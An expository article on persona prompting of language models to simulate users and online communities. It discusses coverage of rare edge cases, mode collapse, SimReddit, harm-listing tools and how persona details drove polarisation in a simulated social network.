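# Persona Prompting of Language Models to Simulate Social Interactions and Explore Edge Cases

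## What persona prompting is and three goals it can serve

Persona prompting makes a large language model answer or act as a particular person. Someone writes a description of that person (age, job, habits, beliefs, aims), called a persona, and puts it into the model's input with an instruction to be that person. Social scientists use personas as stand-ins for survey respondents, designers use them to fill an online community before it has members, and AI companies use them to play awkward or distressed users when testing a chatbot. Product designers and marketers have written personas since the 2000s to keep a type of customer in mind, as *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) recounts, but those were written descriptions that could not reply.

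A chatbot can serve almost everyone well and still fail a user with an unusual illness, an unusual belief, or an unusual mix of ordinary traits. Testers call such a person or situation an edge case. Whether a set of personas includes edge cases depends on its makers' goal. If the goal is coverage, the set should include every relevant kind of person, however rare. If it is population matching, the set should mirror a real population in its true proportions. If it is output diversity, the model's texts only need to differ from one another. People call all three "diverse", but a set that does well on one can do badly on the others.

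### How a description changes the reply

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text such as novels, news articles and forum threads, and a good prediction often depends on who is writing. To predict the next post in a thread, the model needs some representation of the poster's aims and style, so it learns to simulate many characters, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model*. Post-training, which turns the predictor into a product, then refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant that most users meet. Adding a persona to the input makes continuations that suit the described person more probable and other continuations less probable.

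The shift is measurable. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, give a model the same two-way question twice, with personas that differ in a single attribute. For question $q$ and persona $P$ they take the log odds of answer A over answer B,

$$z(q,P)=\log p(A\mid q,P)-\log p(B\mid q,P),$$

and the attribute's effect is the difference between the two values of $z$. Suppose a model gives "take the risky job" a probability of 0.2 when the persona is cautious and 0.5 when the persona likes risk. The log odds are −1.39 and 0, so the effect is 1.39. An attribute that makes no difference has an effect of 0.

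Here is an invented persona of the kind a tester might write:

> You are Doreen, 68, a retired bus driver. You take warfarin, a blood thinner. You have disliked doctors since one misdiagnosed your husband, and you never bring up your medicines unless someone asks. You want something for a sore knee.

A model told to open a conversation with a pharmacy chatbot as Doreen might write, "Knee's been killing me since Sunday. What's the strongest thing I can get without a prescription?" If the tester deletes the sentence about doctors and medicines from the prompt, the model may well mention the warfarin in its opening message. Leaving out the warfarin matters because common painkillers such as ibuprofen raise the risk of bleeding in people who take it. The chatbot fails the test if it recommends ibuprofen without asking Doreen what other medicines she takes.

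Personas vary in length, format and source. In the 63 studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed, some personas were a single line ("You are a conservative person"), some were lists of likes, and others came from survey records or real conversations. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common forms, including a mock interview and a name alone, such as "Ms. Garcia", which leaves the model to infer the rest. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a much longer persona of a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan, which gives his ancestry, income, religion, five personality scores and habit of tapping his feet when he concentrates.

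A persona that strongly changes a model's answers may still change them in the wrong direction. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of small open models with human survey data and found that picking the version that responded more strongly to personas could worsen the match with real people. Correcting the model's overall confidence removed most of the added mismatch, but errors remained in how the model ranked groups of people against each other. Researchers have to check a persona's fidelity, which is how closely the simulated person behaves like the person described, separately from how strongly the persona changes the answers.

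### Answering, interacting, testing

The simplest use of a persona is to ask it questions. Each persona fills in a questionnaire alone, and the researcher tallies the answers. Most such questionnaires use a five-point Likert scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One standard questionnaire is the Big Five Inventory, a personality test that scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

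Averaging a persona's answers to a questionnaire turns the persona into numbers. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses a questionnaire about elderly villagers in rural Japan, one part of which measures community cohesion. Suppose a persona agrees that she belongs in the village (4), strongly agrees that most people there can be trusted (5), and disagrees that she often feels lonely (2). Because loneliness indicates less cohesion, the 2 is reversed to a 4, and her average is 4.33. Two more averages, for attitudes to technology and to tradition, place her at a point in a three-dimensional space. Such a list of numbers is called an embedding. It gives a person or a text a position, so that similar people or texts lie close together. For free text, a separate model computes the embedding, usually with hundreds of numbers or more.

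Personas can also interact with each other. The researcher gives each one an identity, a memory and perhaps some relationships, and what one persona writes becomes part of the next one's input. This produces a conversation or a whole community, where the researcher can observe whether one unusual member changes how the others behave, which isn't possible when each persona answers a questionnaire alone.

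In testing, the model or product under test is called the target, and a model that plays the human side of the conversation, with a persona and a goal, is called a simulated user. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 20 language models as targets on 806 tasks of this sort in six fields, from health advice to travel. The simulated user gets a persona card that the target never sees, so the target must learn the user's needs from the conversation. In five of the six fields, every user with the same task continues from the same opening question and the same saved first reply, so later differences come mainly from the user. A neutral user without a card provides the baseline. The benchmark scores the task and the user's needs separately, and it counts a need only after the user has voiced it and the target has had a chance to respond. Targets that did the task well did not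 always meet those needs. Where no program can check the outcome, another model, called the judge, scores the transcript against a written rubric.

### Defining the three goals

Suppose a researcher has listed the types of people who matter for some product. Type $t$ makes up a share $w_t$ of real users, and in a set of $N$ personas, $n_t$ belong to that type. Coverage is the fraction of types with at least one persona:

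$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of types with } n_t\ge 1}{\text{number of types}}.$$

The shares $w_t$ do not appear in it, so a type that makes up a millionth of users counts as much as one that makes up half. Population matching requires $n_t/N$ to be close to $w_t$ for every type, and each answer to be as common among the simulated people as among real people. Output diversity is the average distance between all pairs of texts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ that the model wrote, regardless of type. The distance is usually measured between the texts' embeddings.

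Paglieri and colleagues call coverage "support coverage" and population matching "density matching". They argue for coverage because outliers tend to cause the critical failures in stress tests, yet a set tuned to match a population can leave them out and still match it almost as well, since they are so rare. Real traits have no sharp boundaries, so researchers measure coverage over a space of questionnaire scores, using more elaborate formulas than the fraction above.

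Even a very large collection of personas cannot cover every combination of attributes. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, each with up to 1,290 attributes, but just 33 two-valued attributes allow about 8.6 billion combinations. The maker of a collection therefore has to decide which types of people matter, and missing a type that nobody thought to list does not lower the coverage score. The maker also has to distinguish rare people from impossible ones. The rules in MatrAIx exclude a person whose first language is English and who knows no English, but keep one whose English is only basic.

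The model also has to behave as the persona would. In 366 of 400 controlled MatrAIx trials, the models showed the assigned behaviour, or held it back when the persona called for that. They did so less reliably when operating an app than when chatting or filling in a survey. If the model playing Doreen volunteers that she takes warfarin in the first message, her persona adds no coverage to the set.

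### One user in 1,000

Suppose one user in 1,000 is like Doreen, who takes a blood thinner but doesn't mention it. The number is invented, but serious risks can be about this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent.

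A tester draws 25 personas at random in true proportions. Each draw misses the Doreens with probability 0.999, and all 25 miss them with probability $0.999^{25}\approx 0.975$. The chance of including at least one is therefore

$$1-0.999^{25}\approx 2.5\%.$$

Of every 40 such samples, 39 include nobody like her. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such person, the tester needs $n\approx 2{,}995$ draws, so that $0.999^n\le 0.05$. Even that sample will include only about three people like her on average, too few to estimate how often the chatbot fails them.

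When the goal is coverage, the tester lists "takes a risky medicine and does not say so" among the types that matter and writes a persona for it. One Doreen in a set of 25 is 4% of the set, forty times the true share of people like her. The tester wants this overrepresentation, though it would distort a set meant to mirror the population.

Output diversity doesn't help here. Twenty-five requests about a sore knee can include a formal letter, a text in slang and a rambling story about a gardening accident, with embeddings far apart, even though every writer is an ordinary user who takes no risky medicine. Conversely, Doreen's opening message could match a healthy 30-year-old's word for word, so the distance between the two texts would be zero although only Doreen is in danger.

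Text distance can mislead even about content. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) used an embedding measure to compare models' free-form answers, and Ernie 4.5 appeared to be the clearest outlier in content. On inspection, the distance came from wordiness and formatting. When restricted to one-word answers, Ernie 4.5 fell in the more conformist half of the models.

### Mode collapse

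The 2.5% figure assumes that users are drawn in their true proportions. A tester who asks a language model to invent 25 users probably won't get such a sample because of mode collapse, a model's tendency to give a few typical answers where many are possible. Parikh put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each in the full design. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked for any word. In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable data on people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's.

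*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces mode collapse to the human ratings that developers use in post-training, because raters systematically prefer text that feels familiar. These ratings are unlikely to be the whole cause. In the open models whose intermediate versions Parikh could test, the largest shift towards the common answers came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example replies, and later stages changed little.

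Mode collapse also affects the people a model invents. Paglieri and colleagues found that simply telling a model to generate diverse personas typically produced a population that clustered around stereotypes and lacked extreme or unusual combinations of traits. If mode collapse reduces people like Doreen from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the chance of finding one among 25 personas falls from 2.5% to 0.25%.

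### What a result permits one to conclude

When the chatbot recommends ibuprofen to Doreen, the tester learns that this failure is possible. The simulation needs fairly little fidelity to show this. Doreen does not have to resemble the average patient on warfarin, as long as some real person could plausibly send her messages, which a reader can judge from the transcript. MatrAIx relies on a similar argument that an imperfect but varied set of simulated users can still expose problems before release. Passing a test is weaker evidence, because a chatbot that fails Doreen half the time has an even chance of passing any single test.

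How often the failure happens in the world is a separate matter, and it needs population weights. If the target fails a share $f_t$ of the users of type $t$, its overall failure rate is

$$F=\sum_t w_t f_t.$$

Suppose repeated tests show that the chatbot gives dangerous advice to half of the Doreens and to 0.2% of everyone else. Then $F = 0.001\times 0.5 + 0.999\times 0.002 \approx 0.0025$, or about one user in 400. In a coverage set of 25 personas that includes five variations on Doreen, the expected failure rate is about 10%, forty times the rate for the public. The raw percentage from a coverage set depends mostly on how many difficult personas the tester included.

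OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 at 92% compliance with its desired behaviour on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. It had picked conversations likely to produce bad replies, so the remaining 8% doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT goes wrong with such users. OpenAI itself warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Adjusting the results to reflect real use would require knowing how common these mental-health conditions are among users, which is also hard to measure. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people without it than with it, so OpenAI offers its prevalence figures only as current best estimates.

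Paglieri and colleagues point out that a set of personas covering every type can later be re-sampled to match any target population. In the notation above, this means attaching the weights $w_t$ afterwards. No weight can restore a type with $n_t=0$. The researcher must also know the weights and have enough faithful personas of each type to estimate the rate $f_t$, so Doreen alone is not enough, however many people she represents.

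A set of personas matched to a population can directly estimate how common something is in that population, provided the personas also behave like its members. Li, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 personas for each US state from census data on age, sex, race and location, then had language models add progressively more detail. The simulated 2024 presidential vote was closest to the real one when the personas contained only census data. With the most model-written detail, the Democrats won every state in the simulation. The added text had shifted the personas' opinions, even though their age and race proportions remained correct.

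Matching the average answer is not enough either. If half of a group answers 1 on a Likert scale and half answers 5, a simulation in which everyone answers 3 has the correct mean but includes no one who holds either view. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) therefore treats recovering broad group patterns as useful for comparing large segments of a population or testing question wordings, but not as evidence that any one simulated respondent can replace a real one. To support that claim, a simulation must also reproduce how much people within a group differ, how their answers to different questions correlate, and where they contradict themselves or skip a question. Many studies do not specify which group they simulate. Of the 63 that Batzner and colleagues reviewed, 43% targeted an unspecified general population, and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

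High output diversity shows only that the model did not repeat itself. This is useful when the goal is varied text, as in brainstorming, or when a tester wants to see whether a chatbot handles the same request in many phrasings. Diversity does not show how many of the authors, if any, were people like Doreen.

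## SimReddit: populating an online community before it opens

People who start an online community have to write its rules before they know who will join. They can try the design on a few friends, but friends seldom troll each other or post advertisements, as strangers might. Large platforms can test a change on a fraction of their users, but a new community has too few users for that, and those it attracts may lose trust if the rules keep changing.

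*Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) proposed filling an online community with simulated members before it opens. This was an early statement of the idea that a crowd of personas can expose unforeseen problems. The paper's tool, SimReddit, imitates Reddit, a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits, each with its own goal and rules. The researchers interviewed 16 people who had designed or moderated online spaces. Thirteen found it daunting to picture success and failure in advance. One said that rules were usually "set in reaction to the dumpster fire". Nine thought it wrong to try an untested design on real people.

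### From ten personas to a thousand

The designer gives SimReddit a goal, some rules and, by default, ten personas. Each persona is only a name and a phrase, such as Yuna Kim, "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, then extends the list to 1,000 personas. It added campers and fishers to a list of bird-watchers and hikers, and a doctoral student of international economics and another professor to a list of diplomats, professors and students. The new personas thus stay close to the designer's own idea of who will join, so surprises have to come mainly from what the personas write.

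To generate a post, the tool puts one persona into a prompt together with the community's goal and rules. For a community about psychotherapy, one prompt described Layla Li, a student social worker who shares comments that are "not encouraging suicide, not anti-therapy, not trolling". The prompt then opened an HTML tag labelled as a Reddit headline. Because GPT-3 was trained on many web pages, it wrote a headline and closed the tag, and the program cut off the text there.

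Replies follow a random stopping rule. For each thread the tool draws a probability $p$ from a normal distribution centred on 0.65. It adds a reply with probability $p$, then tries again, and stops at the first failure or at a limit of about eight replies. If $p$ is exactly 0.65, the average number of replies is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{8}0.65^k\approx 1.8.$$

About 35% of posts get no reply, and 3% of threads reach the length limit. Half the time, SimReddit generates a reply from a new persona. Otherwise it picks a persona already in the thread, but never the one who posted last. The personas have no memory beyond the current thread, unlike agents in later simulations, which act repeatedly over time.

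### Inserting a troll, then a moderator

With the "what if" function, the designer picks a message and decides who answers it. The tool replaces the next persona with the requested one, whose description can be as short as "shares trolling comments". The "multiverse" function regenerates the whole community, or a thread from a chosen message onwards, to show other ways it could have gone. For this, the researchers raised the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 0.7 to 0.8.

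One of the 16 designers, P11, planned a machine-learning community and wrote a sample post by a newcomer who had learned Python two months earlier and wanted to know where to start. The researchers inserted a troll, who replied that nobody there would take such a beginner seriously. P11 then wrote a moderator's warning that the community would block the troll if the comments continued, and the tool generated three reactions. The troll apologised and claimed to have meant well in the first, called the community a joke in the second, and insisted on having told the truth in the third. P11 decided to let the apologetic troll stay, ban the mocking one permanently and ban the defiant one temporarily, and considered sharing this plan with other moderators.

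This is a useful rehearsal, but the troll was there because someone had asked for one. If the troll apologises in one of three versions, that doesn't mean a third of real trolls would apologise. Reruns also differ from the original even when the designer changes nothing, so a thread may be calmer by chance rather than because of the moderator.

Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, fixed this last problem with a simulator called COSMOS. It runs every conversation twice from the same random seed, so identical inputs give identical outputs. The two versions differ only after a moderator intervenes in one of them, because either a member remembers the moderator's message or someone else's post has changed. The simulated community had 25 profiles with sampled combinations of personality traits, plus five outliers added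 for their unusual combinations.

A standard warning changed total toxicity by between −6% and +5% over five runs. Warnings that a model wrote for each offender, in whatever tone it chose, reduced toxicity by about 8% to 11% in four of the five. The strictest ban cut toxicity by roughly half but also removed 45% of all content, some of it harmless. Fidone and colleagues acknowledge that it remains to be tested whether real users react to moderators as these simulated users did.

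### Telling simulated threads from real ones

To test realism, Park and colleagues chose 50 subreddits created on or after GPT-3's release date, so its training data could not have included them. They recruited 200 participants in four groups of 50. Each participant looked through the subreddits and tried to tell the real thread from the synthetic one in each of 100 pairs. The groups differed only in where the synthetic threads came from.

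| Source of the synthetic threads | Pairs misidentified |
|---|---|
| SimReddit | 41% |
| SimReddit without personas | 34% |
| Crowdworkers who read the goal and rules | 32% |
| SimReddit without the goal and rules | 21% |

Participants could still pick out the real thread 59% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. SimReddit's score fell by seven points without the personas and by twenty without the community description. Much of the realism therefore came from staying on topic. The crowdworkers are a fairly weak comparison because they were strangers paid to spend about ten minutes writing as though they belonged to the community.

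Human readers also miss many differences between real and generated text. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained a classifier to separate the imitations from real replies. With ordinary persona prompts, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. Better prompts, and picking the best of 20 candidate replies, lowered this to between 70% and 80%. Toxicity was one of the most useful clues on all three platforms. Most of these models were small and none was GPT-3, so the figures don't carry over to SimReddit, but they do suggest that fooling human readers is a weak test of realism.

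A more basic limitation is that the evaluation did not measure coverage, because participants judged one pair at a time. SimReddit could have scored just as well by producing 1,000 believable threads in which everyone was polite.

### What the designers had missed

In the other evaluation, each of the 16 designers drafted a subreddit they wished existed. They read a simulation of it for five to ten minutes, revised the draft, and read a new simulation. All of them found something they hadn't expected, and 15 changed their design.

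Some surprises were pleasant, as when a designer who wanted to list events in Pittsburgh found simulated members looking for sightseeing companions. But most revisions were meant to prevent trouble. In a community for people moving to Los Angeles, a business owner answered a single mother's request for tips by promoting his estate agency, so the designer added a rule against promotion. The designer of an international-affairs community had already banned misinformation and heavy bias, but realised after reading a simulated headline about Russian troops in Ukraine that troll farms might come anyway and that moderators would need to watch for them.

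Other problems were harder to think of in advance because they depended on the topic. In a community about non-fiction books, the designer saw that someone could harass members who didn't speak English by recommending white supremacist literature. The designer of a forum on urban exploration saw that taunts about being afraid of dangerous places could easily become misogynistic. The trolls that the researchers inserted did not surprise 15 of the 16 designers, but it helped to see what a troll would say in their particular community, such as calling Counter-Strike players "noobs" or "washed up".

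Park and colleagues think the threads work by reminding designers of similar things they have seen in real communities. If so, part of the knowledge comes from the designer, and a beginner might read the same thread without noticing anything wrong. The study had no comparison group that spent the same amount of time rereading its own drafts or working through a checklist, so we can't tell how many of the 15 would have made changes anyway.

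Ten designers were pleased with how the community changed after their revisions, but their approval is not evidence that the new rules would work.

SimReddit applies a rule by describing every member as someone who already follows it, as the prompt for Layla Li did. If the designer adds "be kind", the prompt describes kind people and the posts become kinder, but real newcomers may not even read the rules.

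*Prototyping Digital Social Spaces through Metaphor-Driven Design* (Hong, Di Paola and colleagues, 2025) starts from an even vaguer idea, a user's description of a place such as "a personal bar where people share their daily lives". The system turns the description into platform features and adds simulated members. Users found the result authentic when the posts, messages and visible identities suited the place they had in mind. Meeting users' expectations is a sensible goal for a design tool, but a designer looking for edge cases needs a simulation that departs from them.

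### Would the simulation have contained the real problems?

Let $K$ be the set of problems that a community has in its first year, and $S$ the set of problems that appear in its simulation. The share of real problems that the designer could have seen in advance is

$$\frac{|S\cap K|}{|K|}.$$

Neither evaluation measured this. The designers' study ended with the interviews, before any of the communities had a history. The 50 existing subreddits had histories, but the researchers used their public threads only for the guessing test, and moderators had presumably already removed the worst posts. Comparing the simulated threads with the moderators' records would have come much closer to answering the question.

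Park and colleagues warn about false negatives, because a tool that reveals some problems can make its user too confident that there are no others. They expect a simulation to show more variety than a small group of test users would, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

Even with 1,000 personas, a designer can easily miss a rare problem, because they see only the personas in the threads they read. Under SimReddit's reply rule, a thread has a little over two participants on average, so a designer who reads 40 threads sees about 90 of the personas. If only one of the 1,000 would cause a certain problem, the designer has about a 9% chance of seeing that persona.

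The model's knowledge also limits the simulation. GPT-3's training data ended before COVID-19 became known, and when asked about the disease, it described it as an amendment to a Brazilian constitution. In a simulated community about COVID vaccines, it still produced a member who told others to drop vaccines altogether, because it could draw on older arguments about flu shots. In a community for people with long COVID, whose name offered fewer clues, it wrote posts that made little sense. Such a simulation can show familiar conflicts in a new setting, but it is less likely to show conflicts that depend on something new.

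A later study, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025), compared 30 simulations of a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, with 30 month-long samples of the real forum. Nearly all the simulated topics (99.6%) had a counterpart in the real discussions. But the simulated opening posts were more toxic than the real ones, with an average score of 0.116 compared with 0.031, while the simulated comments were less toxic than the real ones. A designer who relied on the simulation might have moderators screen new posts when the replies needed more attention.

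The simulation also lacked extremely active users. In a typical real sample, the most active 1% of users wrote 30% of the opening posts, compared with 5% in the simulation. People who post all day are rare but can dominate a small forum, and matching the topics did not add them to the simulation.

### Hostile members after assistant training

Park and colleagues used the original GPT-3, a base model with no post-training as an assistant. They regarded its ability to imitate trolls as "a feature, not a bug". Most models a designer would use today have had assistant training, which discourages this sort of writing.

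*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) compared the base versions of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with versions trained to follow instructions. The base versions tended to answer offensive prompts with toxic text, with toxicity probabilities sometimes above 98%. The instruction-trained versions produced much less toxic text, though still some.

An assistant told to play a hostile person may do it less faithfully than it plays a kind one. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of that year on 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains. A judge model deducted points whenever a character behaved out of keeping with its description. The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good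 characters and the egoists. This matters for online communities, where people who just want to sell something are probably more common than people who want to do harm.

The models also wrote open hostility where a character was supposed to scheme. In one scene, a manipulative queen had to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had her call him an "arrogant fool", and he threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, which ranked lower as a general chatbot, wrote a tense exchange of hints and probing questions. A designer who used Claude Opus 4.1 would see plenty of open insults, which are easy to write a rule against, but might never see the member who spends weeks winning people's trust before asking for money.

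Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they did not test base versions of the same models, so they can't rule out other explanations, such as subtle villains being harder to write.

Models can also be too toxic. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models given real users' tweets as examples often wrote replies more toxic than those tweets, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The wording of the prompt also matters, even for a model with its safety restrictions removed. Fidone and colleagues compared such a model's toxicity scores with those of real Reddit comments using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 1.37 when the prompt didn't mention toxic language, 0.57 when it allowed such language, and 0.07 when it told the model to fit the level of toxicity to the persona.

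Tomašević and colleagues also chose an uncensored model, because standard ones tend towards politeness and consensus. Present-day simulated users are often too agreeable, and this can affect simulations of ordinary members too. When GPT-5 and Qwen3.5 imitated particular Reddit users in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), they wrote long, hedged replies that sounded like an assistant. A much smaller model did better after training that rewarded it for writing replies that were hard to tell from the real user's.

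Current models can therefore produce hostile members, but a designer can't assume the models will do so unprompted or realistically. If a simulation built on an assistant contains no hostility, the cause may be the model rather than the community's rules.

### AHA! and lists of harms

A designer can also ask directly who might be harmed, without simulating any conversations. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that does this for planned AI systems. GPT-3 suggests stakeholders (people the system might affect), and each becomes a row in a table. Each of the 16 columns is a way the system might go wrong, defined by four either/or choices, such as whether the error is a false positive or a false negative, and whether it happens once or repeatedly.

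For each cell, the tool generates an unfinished story. In one story about a hiring system, the reader is an applicant whom the system has wrongly classified as unqualified, and the text ends with "you may be harmed because...". Three crowdworkers complete each story, and GPT-3 completes it three times. Across five scenarios, including loan applications and disease diagnosis, this produced 4,113 answers. The researchers judged only 7% of them to be meaningless or not harms.

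Crowdworkers and GPT-3 together found more kinds of harm than either did alone. For a system that checks employees' messages for toxic language, crowdworkers named an average of 13.7 kinds per stakeholder, GPT-3 named 14.1, and the combined list had 19.2. The combined list drew on twice as many answers, which would make it longer even if both sources tended to give similar answers. Their answers did differ somewhat. Overall, crowdworkers gave more examples of legal and reputational harm, while GPT-3 gave more examples of poor service and lost opportunities.

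AHA! pairs every listed stakeholder with every listed failure, so it covers every combination in its table, while SimReddit draws people at random and can miss some. However, the stakeholders in AHA! don't respond to each other. It might list "newcomers feel unwelcome" as a harm, but it could not show P11 how a troll responds to a warning. Both tools depend on their starting lists. For example, AHA! produces no story for a stakeholder missing from its rows.

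Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results, and all of them found plausible harms they thought they would have missed. One, for example, had not considered the stress on human content moderators. Several worried about the length of the lists, because someone still has to decide which of several hundred harms need action. Some also feared that teams would copy the answers instead of thinking for themselves, so Buçinca and colleagues recommend using the tool mainly as a second check.

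Later tools changed both the lists and the way people review them. *ECHO* (2025) combines stakeholders with types of bias and has people and models choose from a fixed set of harms, which makes the answers easier to compare but excludes any harm outside the set. *Farsight* (2024) brings the exercise into the software that developers use to write prompts. According to *RiskLens* (2026), it finds reports of past incidents that resemble the application under development and lets the developer edit the suggested uses, stakeholders and harms. An incident report is evidence that something has gone wrong at least once, which a simulated thread or an invented story can't provide, but searching past incidents won't find harms that haven't happened yet.

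## A simulated social network and its dependence on persona details

SimReddit's designers read individual threads to look for problems. Researchers can also experiment on a simulated community by changing one feature of the platform, rerunning the simulation and measuring the difference. Outsiders can rarely do this on real platforms, which have restricted researchers' access. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) used this method to test whether a redesign could make political discussion less divided.

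The 500 personas came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey that asks Americans about their backgrounds, votes and political views. They were meant to match the American population. Each persona included a respondent's age, gender, income, education, religion, party, ideology and interests, and a language model added an occupation and more detailed hobbies. GPT-4o-mini played the network's members in the main runs, and two other models produced the same broad patterns.

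### One step on the platform

At each step, the program picks one agent at random. An agent is a persona together with the model that plays it.

1. The agent receives ten posts. Five come from accounts it follows. The other five come from strangers, and the program favours posts that other agents have often reposted.
2. If the agent is considering a new post, it also sees ten headlines, drawn at random from 210,000 news items.
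3. The model reads this material along with the persona, then reposts something or writes a post about one of the headlines.
4. After a repost, the agent sees the author's biography and follower count and decides whether to follow that author.

Each repost affects whose posts users see later. Suppose the program picks a 32-year-old data analyst and strong Democrat. She reposts a stranger's comment on health care, reads his biography and follows him. His posts can now appear in the followed half of her timeline, and her own followers may see her repost and follow him too.

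### Three problems and six changes

After 10,000 steps, the network had three problems often blamed on real platforms. The first was division by party. If $E$ is the number of follows across party lines and $I$ the number within a party, the E–I index is

$$\text{EI}=\frac{E-I}{E+I}.$$

EI is −1 when nobody follows anyone from the other party and 0 when half of all follows cross party lines. It averaged −0.84 over five runs. The share of follows that cross party lines is $(1+\text{EI})/2$, so 8% of follows did.

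The second problem was unequal attention. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts. The third was that more partisan agents attracted more followers. However, the correlation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation, and in one of the five runs it was 0.01.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes. They made each one more drastic than a company plausibly would, to see the largest effect it could have.

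| Change | Result compared with the base platform |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts newest first | Attention much more equal; partisan agents gained influence; party division remained |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Largest following fell from 203 to 132; little else changed |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little change |
| Favour posts that software scores as empathetic and well reasoned | Cross-party follows rose from 8% to 13%; partisan agents lost most of their advantage; attention slightly less equal |
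| Hide follower and repost counts | Agents followed others more readily; little else changed |
| Hide biographies | Little change |

Even the rise to 13% was modest, and one of the five base runs had reached the same figure without any change. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that the problems may come from the basic design of social media, in which people repost what provokes them and those reposts determine whom others discover and follow. If so, adjusting the algorithm will not help much.

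They describe the base platform as having no recommendation algorithm, but half of each timeline consisted of strangers' posts chosen largely for their popularity. When they removed the preference for popular posts, the Gini coefficient for followers, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for complete inequality, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. This form of recommendation therefore caused much of the inequality. The party division remained, which supports their explanation for it, provided that the agents choose whom to follow roughly as people do.

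### Removing the partisan statements

*The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026) tested how much the personas mattered. The work was done at the University of Amsterdam, as was Larooij and Törnberg's study. Törnberg then joined Michailidis and Santos for a larger study, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), which used the same simulation framework with 500 agents, 5,000 steps and ten runs for each version of the personas.

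One of their example personas is a married 32-year-old data analyst from California who likes wine tasting and podcasts. The researchers removed three layers of political information from such personas, one after another:

- **Loves and hates.** ANES respondents rate parties, politicians and groups from 0 to 100. The researchers had turned ratings of 90 or more into "You love..." and ratings of 10 or less into "You hate...". The data analyst loves Joe Biden and journalists, and hates Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association.
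- **Party.** An example is "You are a strong Democrat."
- **Vote.** This is the statement of whom the person voted for in 2020.

Even without all three, the analyst considers herself slightly liberal and thinks health care and race relations are among the country's most important problems.

With the full personas, almost no follows crossed party lines, and deleting the loves and hates did not change this. Also deleting the party statement produced the largest increase in cross-party follows, moving their share towards 21.5%, the rate in a real Twitter network of US state legislators. Republican agents came close to that rate after these two deletions, while Democratic agents did so only after the statement about their vote was deleted too. With the full personas, strongly partisan agents also received more reposts than others. As statements were deleted, this advantage shrank and agents engaged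 more with less polarising content.

These results are for GPT-4o-mini on a feed that favoured posts from the other party. The pattern also held on a chronological feed and with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini was expensive, so its simulation used only 200 agents and 2,000 steps.

Each agent also has a public biography, which is the only part of its persona that other agents see. Removing the partisan statements from only the biographies had little effect, so the division came mainly from the agents' private instructions and much less from agents recognising opponents by their profiles.

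The agents were already polarised before they interacted. Michailidis and colleagues gave each one a questionnaire and compared the answers with those of the ANES respondents. With full personas, the gap between an agent's warmth towards its own party and towards the other was 15 points larger than the respondents' gap on the 100-point scale. Deleting the loves and hates from the personas corrected this, and further deletions made the gap too small. Every Democratic agent with a full persona called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. The ANES sample, and therefore the persona set, presumably includes strong partisans who get on well with people from the other party, but no agent behaved like them.

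In another test, half of the agents received the sentence "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer". This didn't reduce the political division. But as the political statements disappeared, the agents increasingly divided over soccer, though never as strongly as they had over politics.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause may be salience, meaning how much a fact influences someone's behaviour. Everyone surveyed answers questions about politics, including people who seldom think about it. Each answer then becomes an instruction in the persona, which the model rereads before every repost and follow.

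### Platform effects and persona effects

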